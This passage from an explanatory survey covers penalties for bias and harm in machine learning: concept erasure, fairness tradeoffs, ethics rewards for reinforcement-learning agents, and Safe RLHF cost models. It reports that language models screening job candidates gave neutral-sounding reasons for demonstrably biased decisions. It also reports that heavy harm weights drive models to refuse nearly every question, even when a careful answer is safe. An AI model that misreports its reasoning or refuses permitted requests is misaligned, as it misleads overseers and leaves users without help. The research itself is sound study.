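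Removing one direction barely changes the distances between words. After debiasing, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that screens résumés could still learn to treat typically female words alike because they remain close together. The percentages would probably be lower for ordinary vocabulary, since the test used the words most strongly associated with a gender, but those were the words that most needed debiasing.

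### Better removal since 2025

Most early methods guarded only against linear attackers, which take a weighted sum of the numbers in a representation. In July 2025, *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* still described removal that also defeats more flexible attackers as "largely an open problem".

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, replaced the adversary with a formula for statistical dependence. Like distance covariance, the formula is zero only when the representation and the attribute are independent. On three tests with a language model fine-tuned for the task, attackers scored 12 to 14 points above chance against the best earlier method, and about chance against the new method, Obliviator.

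Removing gender information also made the representations less useful for other tasks, but the loss was smaller for more capable language models. Akbari and colleagues infer that much of the loss comes from how a particular model entangles gender with other information, and may not reflect a real-world link between the two.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, reduced the loss further. They train an encoder to strip gender from a representation and a decoder to rebuild the original from the stripped version plus the person's gender. Since the decoder gets gender separately, the stripped version can drop it but has to keep everything else. The objective is again a weighted sum:

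total = rebuilding error + λ × dependence on gender

The new method was tested on short biographies, where the task was to identify the person's profession from 28 options. When attackers could predict gender with only about 56% accuracy, close to chance, a classifier still identified the profession 74% of the time. At the same level of gender removal, the figure for Obliviator was 61%, even though it had used the profession labels and the new method had not.

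Simai and colleagues prove that removal is complete if the rebuilding is perfect, the stripped version is independent of gender, and everything else worth keeping is also independent of gender. Professions do not meet the last condition. If nine in ten nurses are women, a representation that identifies nurses also contains information about gender. Simai and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee fairness.

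In the profession test, both methods filtered the output of a language model whose parameters stayed fixed. These results are good evidence that developers can now remove an attribute from a representation, but not that training with a penalty makes a model stop using it.

### Removing gender from faces

Reducing the information about gender in a model's features does not ensure more equal treatment, as Cherepanova and colleagues found with face recognition. They added a small network that altered the features produced by a trained face recognizer so that an adversary could no longer tell men from women. One version led the adversary to classify women as men, and the other led it to classify men as women.

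| Features altered | Men recognized | Women recognized | Gap (points) | Adversary's accuracy on gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 89.5% | 4.6 | 97.4% |
| Women's | 92.2% | 83.8% | 8.4 | 44% |
| Men's | 87.7% | 85.9% | 1.8 | 56% |

Altering women's features nearly doubled the accuracy gap, while altering men's features narrowed it only by making the network less accurate for both groups. In each case accuracy fell most for the group whose features were altered, probably because the changes also disturbed details that distinguish one person from another. The adversary's score was about equally low in both versions, so it could not be used to tell which one had made recognition more equal.

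The figures of 44% and 56% add up to 100% because the adversary had started predicting the same gender for every face, "male" in one version and "female" in the other. The adversary had failed, but gender could still have been present in the features. Testing for that would take a newly trained attacker like Elazar and Goldberg's.

### Why complete removal conflicts with accuracy

Even perfect removal of group information causes errors when base rates differ, because it forces the lender to approve the same share of each group. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that the two groups' error rates must then add up to at least the difference between their base rates.

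The proof is short. Suppose the lender approves a share r of a group in which a share p would repay. If p is larger than r, it must refuse at least p − r of the group wrongly, and if r is larger, it must approve at least r − p wrongly. The group's error rate is therefore at least |p − r|. For two groups with the same r,

|p₀ − r| + |p₁ − r| ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

With base rates of 50% and 20%, as in the earlier parity example, the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 30 points, so at least one group has an error rate of 15% or more. Improving the encoder or the data cannot lower this minimum.

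Complete removal also rules out equalized odds for any useful lender. If a share p of a group repays, the lender approves a share of the group equal to p × (approval rate among repayers) + (1 − p) × (approval rate among defaulters). Equalized odds requires both approval rates to be the same across groups. If p differs between groups, the shares approved can then match, as complete removal requires, only if the lender approves defaulters as often as repayers.

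Zhao and Gordon tried adversarial training on census data in which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had high incomes, a difference of 19.7 percentage points.

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of the two groups' error rates (points) | Difference between the groups' error rates (points) | Demographic parity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5 | 11.5 | 18.9 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 | 10.6 | 11.3 |
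| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 | 10.6 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 | 11.2 | 2.8 |

A weight of 5 removed most of the parity gap and raised the overall error by less than a point. Raising the weight to 50 added another 3.5 points of error and narrowed the gap by only 0.4. None of this added error was necessary under the theorem, because the sum of the error rates was already above its lower limit of 19.7 without an adversary. The limit matters more for accurate models because their error rates start lower.

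The gap between men's and women's error rates hardly changed. Zhao and Gordon proved that removing group information helps equalize error rates when nearly the same decision rule is best for both groups and outcomes are not too noisy. They attribute the weak effect here to noise and to differences between the best rules for men and women.

### Evidence for a deeper effect

Some evidence suggests that penalties can change more than the quantity they measure. When Defrance and colleagues compared ten fairness methods, the prejudice remover and an adversarial method called LAFTR also did well on equal opportunity, which neither targets. Methods that change the data before training seldom did. Defrance and colleagues read this as a sign that the two penalties act on bias at a "deeper" level.

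The improvement could also occur simply because the criteria overlap. In the lender's original example, approving half of group B's low scorers at random would make approval rates equal and shrink the equal opportunity gap from 40 points to 10, without changing anything inside the model.

The prejudice remover also made Kamishima and colleagues' small model rely more on the group difference than before. Improvement on a second criterion is therefore weak evidence of a deeper change when that criterion tends to change with the first. The evidence would be stronger if either criterion could easily change without the other, or if the improvement appeared in a different task.

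### A changed disposition or a suppressed signal

An attacker's success in recovering a protected attribute is not conclusive either. A network could represent the attribute without using it, just as a judge who can see a defendant's race may give it no weight. If the aim is a model that values fair treatment, how it is disposed to use the attribute matters more than whether it represents it.

*Aligned but Blind* (2025), a study of how language models interpret the words "black" and "white", argues that alignment training increases implicit bias by making models less aware of race. When prompts referred to race explicitly, a base model formed an average of about 130 race-related internal representations, while an aligned version formed about 52.

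Evidence about disposition has to come from changing something and watching what the model does. Three changes are especially informative.

| Change | If the penalty only suppressed the signal | If the disposition changed |
|---|---|---|
| Alter the attribute inside the network | Decisions shift | Decisions stay about the same |
| Retrain only the final layer | The gap returns | The gap stays small |
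| Move to an unfamiliar context | The gap reopens | The gap stays small |

*The Birth of Bias* (2022) argues that debiasing a representation can work only if the representation influences the model's behavior. In the small language model it studied, altering gender bias in the input embeddings changed bias in a later task.

In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) trained networks to identify professions from biographies. They measured how closely the performance gap between men and women in each profession correlated with the share of women in it. The correlation was 0.76 with ordinary training and 0.32 when they balanced the training data by dropping examples until each profession had equal numbers of men and women. But gender was still about as easy to predict from the representation, and the correlation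 rose to 0.70 when they retrained only the final layer, so most of the improvement by this measure had been in that layer.

The result was different in a task where the network had to work out whom a pronoun refers to. Ordinary training left a performance gap of 6.6 points between sentences that fit gender stereotypes and sentences that contradict them. Adding copies of the training sentences with the genders swapped cut the gap to 2.3 points and made gender harder to read from the representation. Retraining the final layer raised the gap to only 3.7 points, so most of the improvement survived. Both remedies changed the data rather than adding a penalty, but the same test would work on a penalized network. The test shows whether a change reaches the internal representation, but it does not prove that the network was using gender before the retraining, since the new final layer may have learned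 to do so.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) changed both the context in which language models screened job candidates and the network's internals. The prompts included instructions not to discriminate. In simple tests, the models showed almost no bias by race or gender. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12%. Where bias appeared, it favored Black over white candidates and women over men.

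They then found the direction inside each open model that separated the two groups, and moved every candidate to the midpoint along it. If one group averaged 3 on that direction and the other averaged 1, every candidate would get a 2. The differences in interview rates fell below 2.5% in every setting, and usually below 1%. Because the researchers had found the directions in a separate set of synthetic examples, the result is good evidence that the models had been using race and gender and that the simple tests had missed it.

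The same intervention could test a model trained with a fairness penalty. If neutralizing the attribute left its decisions unchanged in both familiar and realistic settings, that would be much better evidence of a changed disposition than a small gap on the training data. Asking the model to explain itself would not be a substitute, because Karvonen and Marks found that models gave neutral-sounding reasons even for demonstrably biased decisions.

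## Ethics penalties for agents in simulated worlds

A lender's model makes one decision about each applicant, but an agent, such as a program that steers a robot or plays a game, makes a long series of decisions, each of which changes the situations it meets next. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent takes an action, the environment changes, and the agent receives a number called a reward. Over many episodes, or runs from start to finish, the agent learns by trial and error a rule, called a policy, for choosing an action in each situation to maximize its total reward.

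Training now raises a number instead of lowering one, so developers subtract the ethics penalty:

total = task reward − λ × violations

Suppose trampling a flower bed saves the agent time worth 3 points but counts as one violation, with a penalty of λ points. The agent scores higher by going around only when λ is above 3. Reinforcement learning doesn't need the reward's gradient, so the penalty can count violations directly instead of using a smooth surrogate. But the system still has to detect violations, and the agent usually has to commit some during training to learn how much they reduce its reward.

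Changing the reward is the most common way to build ethics into such agents. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, a systematic review by Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), lists 22 papers that changed the reward and eight that changed the policy directly. Few teams used the same test environment, and most compared their agent only with one that had no ethical training, so it is hard to tell from these papers which method works best.

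### Penalties for acting unlike people

Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed an early version that derives penalties from human behavior, so that developers don't have to list every ethical rule. They assumed that most people behave ethically most of the time, whatever they are doing. The agent is penalized when it favors an action that people almost never take, and gets a bonus when it moves toward an action that people nearly always take. Both the penalty and the bonus grow with the difference between the agent's action probabilities and people's.

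In one test, a robot crossed a 10-by-10 room to fetch milk. The room held 16 babies, five of them crying. The robot hurt quiet babies if it walked over them and soothed crying babies if it walked to them, but the task reward did not depend on either. There were 48,620 equally short routes, so the robot could take the babies into account without walking farther. With the extra penalties and bonuses, it learned to hurt fewer babies, and it soothed more crying babies than the people in its data had. In a driving test, the agent hit far fewer injured cats without significantly more car crashes.

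The people in these tests were simulated, though. In the milk test they wandered at random and followed the ethical rules 95% of the time, so Wu and Lin had themselves written the ethics into the data. Records of real drivers would make speeding look acceptable, because so many people do it, and could make a harmless but unusual action look wrong.

Later tests of agents' ethical behavior, including the 2023 MACHIAVELLI benchmark, used text-based games. By then, other researchers had begun studying how to guarantee that a penalty was large enough to change what the agent did, which earlier work had not done.

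### The smallest weight that is always enough

*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) presents a method called ethical embedding. It uses two ethical rewards, a negative one for breaking norms and a positive one for praiseworthy acts. An ethical policy has to reach the best possible total on each, so an agent can't make up for broken norms with good deeds. The agent should learn the ethical policy that does best at its task.

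They proved that some weight on the ethical rewards always achieves this, provided that at least one ethical policy exists. Suppose an unethical policy earns 6 more task points than the best ethical policy but 2 fewer ethical points. Any weight above 3, the ratio of those two differences, makes the unethical policy worse overall. A finite environment has a finite number of policies that choose one fixed action in each situation, so one of the unethical policies has the highest ratio, and any weight above that ratio makes them all worse than the best ethical policy. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) states the same result for a single ethical reward.

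Ethical embedding is meant to reach the most ethical end of the trade-off curve, and a large enough weight always gets there. The lender in the earlier example could not reach model C with any λ because C was a compromise in the middle of its trade-off curve, at a point where the curve bulged the wrong way.

The method then calculates how large the weight has to be. It finds the policies that are best for some weight, picks out the ethical ones, and solves for a weight at which they outperform all the others in every state the agent could be in. Developers want the smallest such weight because a larger one interferes more with learning the task. The guarantee applies to the best policy in the environment, and training may not find that policy.

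### Turning back one step from the goal

The requirement that the weight work in every state matters a great deal. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, tested ethical embedding in a small grid world where a robot carries a package across a river over a narrow bridge. People walk around the grid, and some fall into the water and drown unless the robot rescues them. The robot can also push people off the bridge by colliding with them.

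A weight of 0.53 was enough when every episode began from the usual starting position. Covering all possible states required a weight of 3.56, nearly seven times as much, because of one state in which the robot was about to deliver its package and had to turn back to rescue people from the water.

Discounting, the usual practice of giving later rewards less value, helps explain the difference. Suppose each step of delay reduces a reward by 10%, delivery is worth 1 point and ends the episode, and a rescue is worth w points, where w is the weight.

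| Robot's position | Value of delivering directly | Value of rescuing first | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.43 (after 8 steps) | 0.66w (after 4 steps) + 0.35 (after 10) | More than 0.12 |
| One step from delivery | 0.90 (after 1 step) | 0.53w (after 6 steps) + 0.28 (after 12) | More than 1.16 |

From the start, the rescue is a short detour on the way to a distant reward, but near the end, the robot has to put off a reward it could collect at once to make the rescue.

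A developer who tested only ordinary deliveries could therefore choose a weight of 1 and see perfect behavior. In the rare state, that weight would make delivering the package and leaving people in the water the robot's best option. Running more tests of ordinary deliveries would not expose the problem. Dargasz reports training a robot with a weight of 3.45, slightly below the required 3.56. In 1,000 test episodes, that robot rescued all 874 people who needed rescuing and pushed nobody.

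The required weight also depends on the layout. It was 1.95 when a person permanently blocked the left bridge and 2.49 when the person blocked the right one. A robot trained on the first layout and moved to the second pushed people into the water 195 times in 1,000 episodes and completed fewer than half of its deliveries. This was probably mainly because the robot had learned a route over the bridge that was now blocked, rather than because of the weight.

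Calculating the weight exceeded the two-hour limit on a slightly larger map, nine squares by nine with three bridges and four people. Marchesini, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2024) say that a multi-agent version of ethical embedding works only on small problems, and propose an extension that uses deep learning. So for most environments of practical interest, a developer knows that a sufficient weight exists but can't calculate it.

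### Three dilemmas in a survival game

In larger worlds, developers have to train agents with different penalties and compare the results. The fullest such comparison here comes from Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*. They used Craftax, a game in which an agent gathers food and materials, makes tools and tries to survive, and defined three dilemmas in which they expected the wrong action to earn more points:

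- **No Killing.** Cows, bats and snails are easy food, but killing one is a violation. The agent can grow plants instead.
- **Sustainability.** Wood is valuable, but each unit beyond eight in an episode is a violation.
- **Proportional Force.** The agent may kill hostile creatures nearby, but killing one that was more than five squares away is a violation.

Each violation carried a penalty of 10 points. The researchers compared four ways of using it:

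1. Subtract the penalty and, in some runs, end the episode at the first or fourth violation.
2. Multiply the penalty by a fixed weight, trying five weights from 0.1 to 10.
3. Use the Lagrangian method, which adjusts the weight during training to keep the average number of violations within a budget.
4. Score each episode as a whole, so that the game score counts only if that episode stays within its own budget.

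With three random seeds for each setting and some control experiments, the researchers did 183 training runs of a billion steps each. They then tested every agent the same way, with no penalties and no early endings, and counted every violation. They couldn't use the game's own achievement records for this because those register only the first kill of each kind of creature in an episode.

An agent with no penalty scored about 37 points and killed a harmless creature in 95% of its No Killing episodes. All four penalty methods lowered the score to between 31 and 32 when they brought violations close to zero. On a graph of average score against average violations, the methods fell along the same curve. A developer looking only at averages would have no reason to prefer one method to another.

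### Before or after averaging

Averages don't show how violations are spread across episodes. Suppose two agents each play two episodes and score 35 points in both. Agent P kills one creature in each episode, while Agent Q kills none in the first and two in the second, so both average one kill per episode. With a budget of one kill, the fourth method subtracts 1 point per kill and counts almost none of the game score in an episode with two kills, so it scores Agent Q much lower than Agent P.

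| | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Kills in the two episodes | 1 and 1 | 0 and 2 |
| Average kills | 1 | 1 |
| Average score with a plain penalty of 10 per kill | 25 | 25 |
| Budget rule applied to the averages | 33.9 | 33.9 |
| Budget rule applied to each episode, then averaged | 33.9 | 16.5 |

The rule scores the agents equally when it is applied to their averages, because Q's clean episode makes up for its bad one. When it is applied to each episode first, Q gets about 35 for the clean episode and −2 for the bad one. With a plain penalty, the order makes no difference because every kill subtracts the same 10 points in any episode, so no choice of λ can favor P over Q. A group average in fairness has a similar weakness, since it can look equal while one subgroup bears all the harm.

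To train on this rule, Singh and colleagues set the reward at each step to the change in the episode's score under the rule. If an agent has earned 20 points and killed once, a second kill lowers its score by about 21 points, because the agent loses nearly everything it has earned so far. The agent also receives its running totals as input, which show how much of its budget is left.

They then compared agents with similar average scores on No Killing, using about 2,400 test episodes for each.

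| Method | Average score | Episodes with any kill | Episodes with more than one kill | Average kills in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode rule, budget of 1 | 34.2 | 56% | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian method, average budget of 0.5 | 34.3 | 48% | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 76% | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The per-episode agent kept almost perfectly to its budget and scored no lower than the Lagrangian agent. In a control experiment, an agent with a fixed weight received the same running totals, but its worst episodes did not improve. The difference therefore seems to come from the rule itself rather than from access to the totals.

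The gap between the first two methods is small, however, and the Lagrangian agent's training limited it to half a violation per episode on average but did not require it to avoid a second kill in any particular episode. It also killed in fewer episodes than the per-episode agent, which was allowed one kill in each episode and often made it.

The figure of 2.20 also needs care, because the table probably overstates the advantage of the per-episode rule over a well-chosen fixed weight. No weight in the sweep gave results close to those of the other two agents. At a weight of 0.1, the penalty for a kill is only 1 point, while Singh and colleagues estimate that a kill is worth about 2.5. The agent still gained from killing, so it killed more overall, as well as less evenly. The next weight in the sweep, 0.3, raises the penalty to 3 points. A plain weighted agent with a score of 32.9 averaged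 1.18 kills in its worst episodes.

The difference looked larger on Sustainability, where the per-episode agent averaged 1.14 violations in its worst tenth of episodes, against 3.73 for the Lagrangian agent with the closest score. But one training run collapsed, and an extra unit of wood was worth barely more than its 1-point penalty under the rule, so the agent gained little by using its budget.

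The Proportional Force dilemma tested almost nothing, because even with no penalty the agent killed a distant creature in only about one step in 70,000. It did expose a danger in learning an ethical score from examples. The researchers had also trained a small network to imitate their ethical rule, using episodes from other agents. None of the episodes for this dilemma contained more than one violation, and the network then rated three violations as better than one at high game scores.

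### What a budget permits

A budget also allows harm that brings the agent no benefit. When Singh and colleagues raised the No Killing budget from one kill to two and then four, the average score did not rise, but kills in the worst tenth of episodes rose from 1.04 to 1.50 and then 2.10. With a budget of zero, the agent killed almost nothing and scored 30.9.

The rule also depends on where an episode ends. With a budget of one kill per episode, an agent may kill 1,000 creatures over 1,000 episodes without breaking its limit. A household robot that runs all year has no natural endings, as a game does, so its developer would have to decide whether the budget covers an hour, a day or the robot's lifetime. Singh and colleagues argue that good conduct in one episode does not undo harm in another. By the same reasoning, good conduct does not undo earlier harm in the same episode, which supports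 a budget of zero for serious harms.

Their detector also makes mistakes. It measures distance instead of threat, so shooting back at a distant archer counts as aggression. It misses a kill if a new creature takes the dead one's place in the game's memory within the same step. All the results come from one game, with three seeds per setting. The method for spreading the rule over individual steps is exact only without discounting. With discounting, which the main experiments used, it lost about 3 points on No Killing. Singh and colleagues also did not test agents trained directly to improve their worst episodes, which would be a natural comparison.

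### Whether wrongs and points share a scale

The 10-point penalty in Craftax can only be judged against the 2.5 points an agent gets for a kill. If the game's designers had multiplied every score by 100, the same penalty would have deterred almost no agents. λ therefore has to convert between units as well as reflect how much a wrong matters, and it isn't obvious that any number of points is equivalent to a wrong.

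*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2021) studies this problem for an agent whose designers are unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory has a credence, or degree of belief. The simplest approach multiplies each theory's score for an action by its credence and adds up the results. But if one theory's scores are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", the second theory's numbers are a million times larger for the same stakes, so they outweigh the first theory's at almost any credence.

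Their alternative is to give each theory influence in proportion to its credence, however large the numbers it uses. They tried two voting systems. In Nash voting, each theory gets the same budget of votes for an episode, and its credence scales their effect. With two theories, each tends to put all its votes on the action it ranks highest, so the theory with the higher credence wins even when the choice matters little under that theory and a great deal under the other. The agent also misses compromises that would be acceptable under both theories.

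Variance voting instead divides each theory's scores by their typical spread. This handles stakes and compromises better, but an option that no theory favors can change the result. Suppose a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and the agent can divert it toward one. Utilitarianism, which here counts the people harmed, scores diverting at −1 and doing nothing at −5. A duty-based theory that counts only harm the agent causes scores diverting at −1 and doing nothing at 0. With 60% credence in utilitarianism and no other decisions to consider, the agent diverts the trolley.

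Adding a button that sets off a disaster changes what the agent does, even though pressing it is a bad option under both theories. Pressing it scores −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under the duty-based theory. This stretches the utilitarian scores so much that the 4-point difference between the original options shrinks from 2 units of spread to 0.03, while the duty-based difference shrinks only from 2 to 0.22. As a result, the agent now does nothing, and the trolley hits five people.

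Some version of this problem may be unavoidable, since the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no deterministic voting system can have all the properties one would want. Ecoffet and Lehman also allow that a common scale might exist but be hard to find, in which case researchers could try to infer it from people's judgments about particular cases. For an ethics penalty, researchers would ask how many points people would give up to prevent a given harm, and accept that the answer might differ between harms.

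### Strict priorities

Developers can avoid setting an exchange rate between ethics and task reward by ranking ethical requirements above the task. *HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) does this for legal and safety rules by replacing any forbidden action with the closest permitted one. For social norms, it multiplies the task reward by the agent's "reputation", a number between 0 and 1, so an agent with a reputation of 0 gets no task reward. Reputation falls when the agent breaks a norm and recovers as it behaves well.

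The speed at which reputation recovers plays much the same role as λ. In a test where the social norm was to keep off a lawn, the polite route to the goal always scored 67. When reputation recovered in four steps, the route with the most trespassing scored 86, still the best. A route with less trespassing beat the polite one until recovery took nine steps. The developer still has to find a recovery speed that makes the polite route score highest, and that speed depends on how long the routes are.

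Blocking forbidden actions can also leave the agent's own policy unchanged. In one of Dargasz's experiments, a robot trained without such a block learned to cross a bridge where a person was standing. When the block was then switched on, the robot kept trying to enter that bridge and completed none of 1,000 deliveries. It took the clear bridge only after training with the block. Good results may come from a mechanism around the model rather than the model itself, as with the layer that corrected a network's scores in Troxell and colleagues' work.

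Ranking ethics strictly above the task can also be excessive. Dargasz placed a person in the water who couldn't get out but was in no danger of drowning. The robot could go straight to the person or take a slightly longer route and deliver its package on the way. Robots with strict priorities went straight to the person, though few people would have blamed them for the detour. Ethical embedding leads to the same choice because it sets the ethical weight so high that any ethical gain outweighs the task.

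### Giving the agent reasons

Dargasz's main proposal is a robot that acts on reasons. A person in the water is a reason to attempt a rescue, and a person on the bridge is a reason not to push. The robot learns these reasons, and which take priority, from a judge who corrects it case by case. In the experiments, the judge was a program that ranked rescue above not pushing. Anyone can inspect the learned reasons and their ranking to see why the robot acted as it did, which is impossible with a single λ.

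In 1,000 test episodes, the robot rescued all 631 people who fell in but pushed 44 others off the bridge, each time because the two duties conflicted. The robot trained with ethical embedding pushed nobody in the same environment. It had learned that a drowning person would survive long enough for it to wait until the bridge was clear.

Dargasz argues that this apparent success was a form of overfitting, since the time to drown was fixed in the simulation and a real rescuer would not know it. The objection is fair, and the same robot had also learned to wait where a particular person always fell in. But ignoring the odds has a drawback too. In a version with random outcomes, Dargasz placed the reason-based robot in the conflict 1,000 times. When a person in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the robot pushed someone 456 times and completed the rescue 761 times. When the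 chance was 30%, it still put rescue first, pushing someone 450 times but completing the rescue only 413 times. A person who knew those odds might well reconsider, but the robot's reasons did not take probabilities into account.

The approach also relies on rewards. The robot uses reasons to determine which duty applies, but it learns how to carry out each duty from a reward that Dargasz wrote by hand. The judge wanted the robot to stay off an occupied bridge, but the reward penalized only pushes, so the robot learned to walk onto the bridge and stop short of a collision.

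Ghasemi and Crowley (2025) argue in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* that rules tend to fail in ambiguous or changing situations and don't build lasting habits, while a single reward hides the trade-offs between values. They propose judging an agent by whether its good conduct persists when the incentives reverse or its partners change, but they don't run such tests. They also leave open whether any method of this kind can avoid turning all ethical guidance back into a single reward, and suggest that if none can, the limitation may lie in reinforcement learning itself.

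## Harm penalties in language model training

Simple programs can't count a language model's harmful answers as they can count the creatures an agent kills in Craftax. Whether an answer about mixing medicines is harmful, for example, depends on what it says and what the user asked. Developers therefore collect people's judgments of answers, train a second model to imitate those judgments, and use its scores as the reward or the penalty.

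### Learning from comparisons

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has three steps:

1. People read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a reward model to give higher scores to the answers people chose.
3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to earn higher scores.

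The second step turns a difference in scores into a probability:

chance that people prefer answer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, it predicts a 73% chance that people prefer A. The loss is −ln of the probability it gave to the choice people made, so it is 0.31 if they chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding 5 to every score would leave it unchanged, so a reward model trained this way has no natural zero.

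The third step usually includes another penalty, which grows as the language model's answers become less like those of the starting model. This keeps the text readable and makes it harder for training to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

### A reward for help and a cost for harm

A single score has to combine aims that can conflict. A model that refuses every question about poisons is safe, but it cannot help a parent whose child has swallowed something. Anyone judging which of two answers is better overall must weigh help against harm, and people weigh them differently.

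In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The crowdworkers marked an answer as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, then ranked pairs of answers once on each quality. They agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall ranking.

The reward model was trained on the helpfulness rankings. The cost model, which scores how harmful an answer is, was trained on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. Rankings can show that one answer is worse than another, but not whether either is harmful. The labels add this information, so the cost model learns to score harmful answers above zero and safe ones below it.

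Dai and colleagues then trained the language model to earn the highest average reward while keeping its average cost within a limit. They used the Lagrangian method to adjust the weight on the cost during training.

The researchers started from Alpaca-7B, a small model by today's standards, and ran the whole process three times. From the second round on, they also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Crowdworkers labeled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Ratings from human comparisons imply that the final model would beat Alpaca-7B about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

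### Seven fixed weights and a moving one

Dai and colleagues also tested whether the weight on harm had to change during training. For comparison, they trained models on a fixed objective:

score = reward − λ × cost

"Safe RLHF" tested fixed harm penalty weights (λ) of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100, using GPT-4 to compare each trained model's answers with Alpaca-7B's. Weights of 5 or more favored harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness, while weights of 0.5 or less favored helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness. Weights of 1 and 2 avoided these extremes but improved the model less than the adaptive weight did.

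A small calculation shows how a fixed weight produces such extremes. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, prove that the best possible model for a given λ gives each answer a probability proportional to

starting probability × e^((reward − λ × cost)/β)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Suppose β is 1 and a model can answer a question in three ways.

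| Answer | Reward | Cost | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | −1 | 20% | 2% | 10% | 19% | 93% |
| Careful answer | 2 | −0.5 | 30% | 18% | 66% | 78% | 7% |
| Dangerous answer | 3 | 2 | 50% | 81% | 24% | 2% | 0% |

Training makes the dangerous answer more common when harm has no weight. With a weight of 10, the model nearly always refuses, even though the careful answer is also safe. The refusal's harm score is only half a point lower than the careful answer's, but the weight multiplies that difference to 5 points, which is more than the 2 points of reward for being helpful.

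Chittepu and colleagues also prove that the average cost never rises as λ rises, so a developer can find the right weight by repeatedly halving the search range. Such a weight exists whenever some model's average cost is strictly below the limit. The adaptive weight may therefore have done better in the 2023 comparison partly because the fixed weights were widely spaced, with none between 1 and 2 or between 2 and 5. However, the proof assumes that training can set the probability of every answer freely, which is not true of a real network.

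### What a limit on the average allows

Dai and colleagues would have preferred to rule out every harmful answer, but this is hard to do with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. In the example, an average cost of zero requires a λ of about 1.05, and the model then gives the dangerous answer 22% of the time. The safe answers' negative costs offset the dangerous answer's positive cost, much as an agent's clean episodes in Craftax could offset a bad one. Safe RLHF has a setting that tightens the limit, and lowering the limit to −0.5 would reduce the dangerous answers in the example to under 4%.

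A measured average can also meet a limit by luck. If 2 of 100 sampled answers are harmful, a developer can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 6%. To address this problem, Chittepu and colleagues (2025) describe HC-RLHF, a method that replaces Safe RLHF's limit on the average with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability. Like any guarantee based on samples, it applies only to prompts similar to the sampled ones.

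### The case for a fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, return to a fixed weight but apply it only to the excess over the limit:

objective = average reward − λ × (average cost − limit), with no penalty when the average cost is within the limit

As with the lender's three models, any large enough λ then gives the same result. In the example with a limit of −0.5, λ has to be above about 1.84, so with a λ of 10 the model would refuse 18% of the time instead of 93%.

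Pandit and colleagues prove how large the penalty weight λ has to be in general. If rewards range from 0 to 10 and λ is 100, exceeding the limit by 0.1 incurs a penalty of 10, which cancels the largest possible gain in reward. The best model therefore exceeds the limit by at most 0.1. In practice, they used a moderate weight without calculating the minimum, so the theorem may not cover the models they trained. The theorem also limits only the average cost, as Safe RLHF does, and takes the cost model's scores as given.

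Safe RLHF's cost model can score harmless answers as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues describe a prompt from a novelist who wants a character to pick a lock realistically. The model gave a score of 0.80, which counts as unsafe, to a harmless answer that said nobody can do this without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. It gave 0.70 to an answer that refused to help extract information from government databases and called the method "dangerous and unethical". Pandit and colleagues conclude that the cost model reacts to certain words rather than to meaning. A penalty based on such scores would discourage a model from explaining why it refuses.

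They also argue that the rankings can outweigh the safety labels, because five answers make ten pairs but have only five labels, and that this can push the worst of several safe answers above zero. This argument doesn't fit the loss that Dai and colleagues published, which includes both answers' labels with every pair, so the labels' influence grows as fast as the rankings'. When a safe answer's score has reached zero and the other answer in the pair scores no higher, the ranking pushes the score up no harder than the label pushes it down. The sensitivity to particular words is a more plausible cause of the errors.

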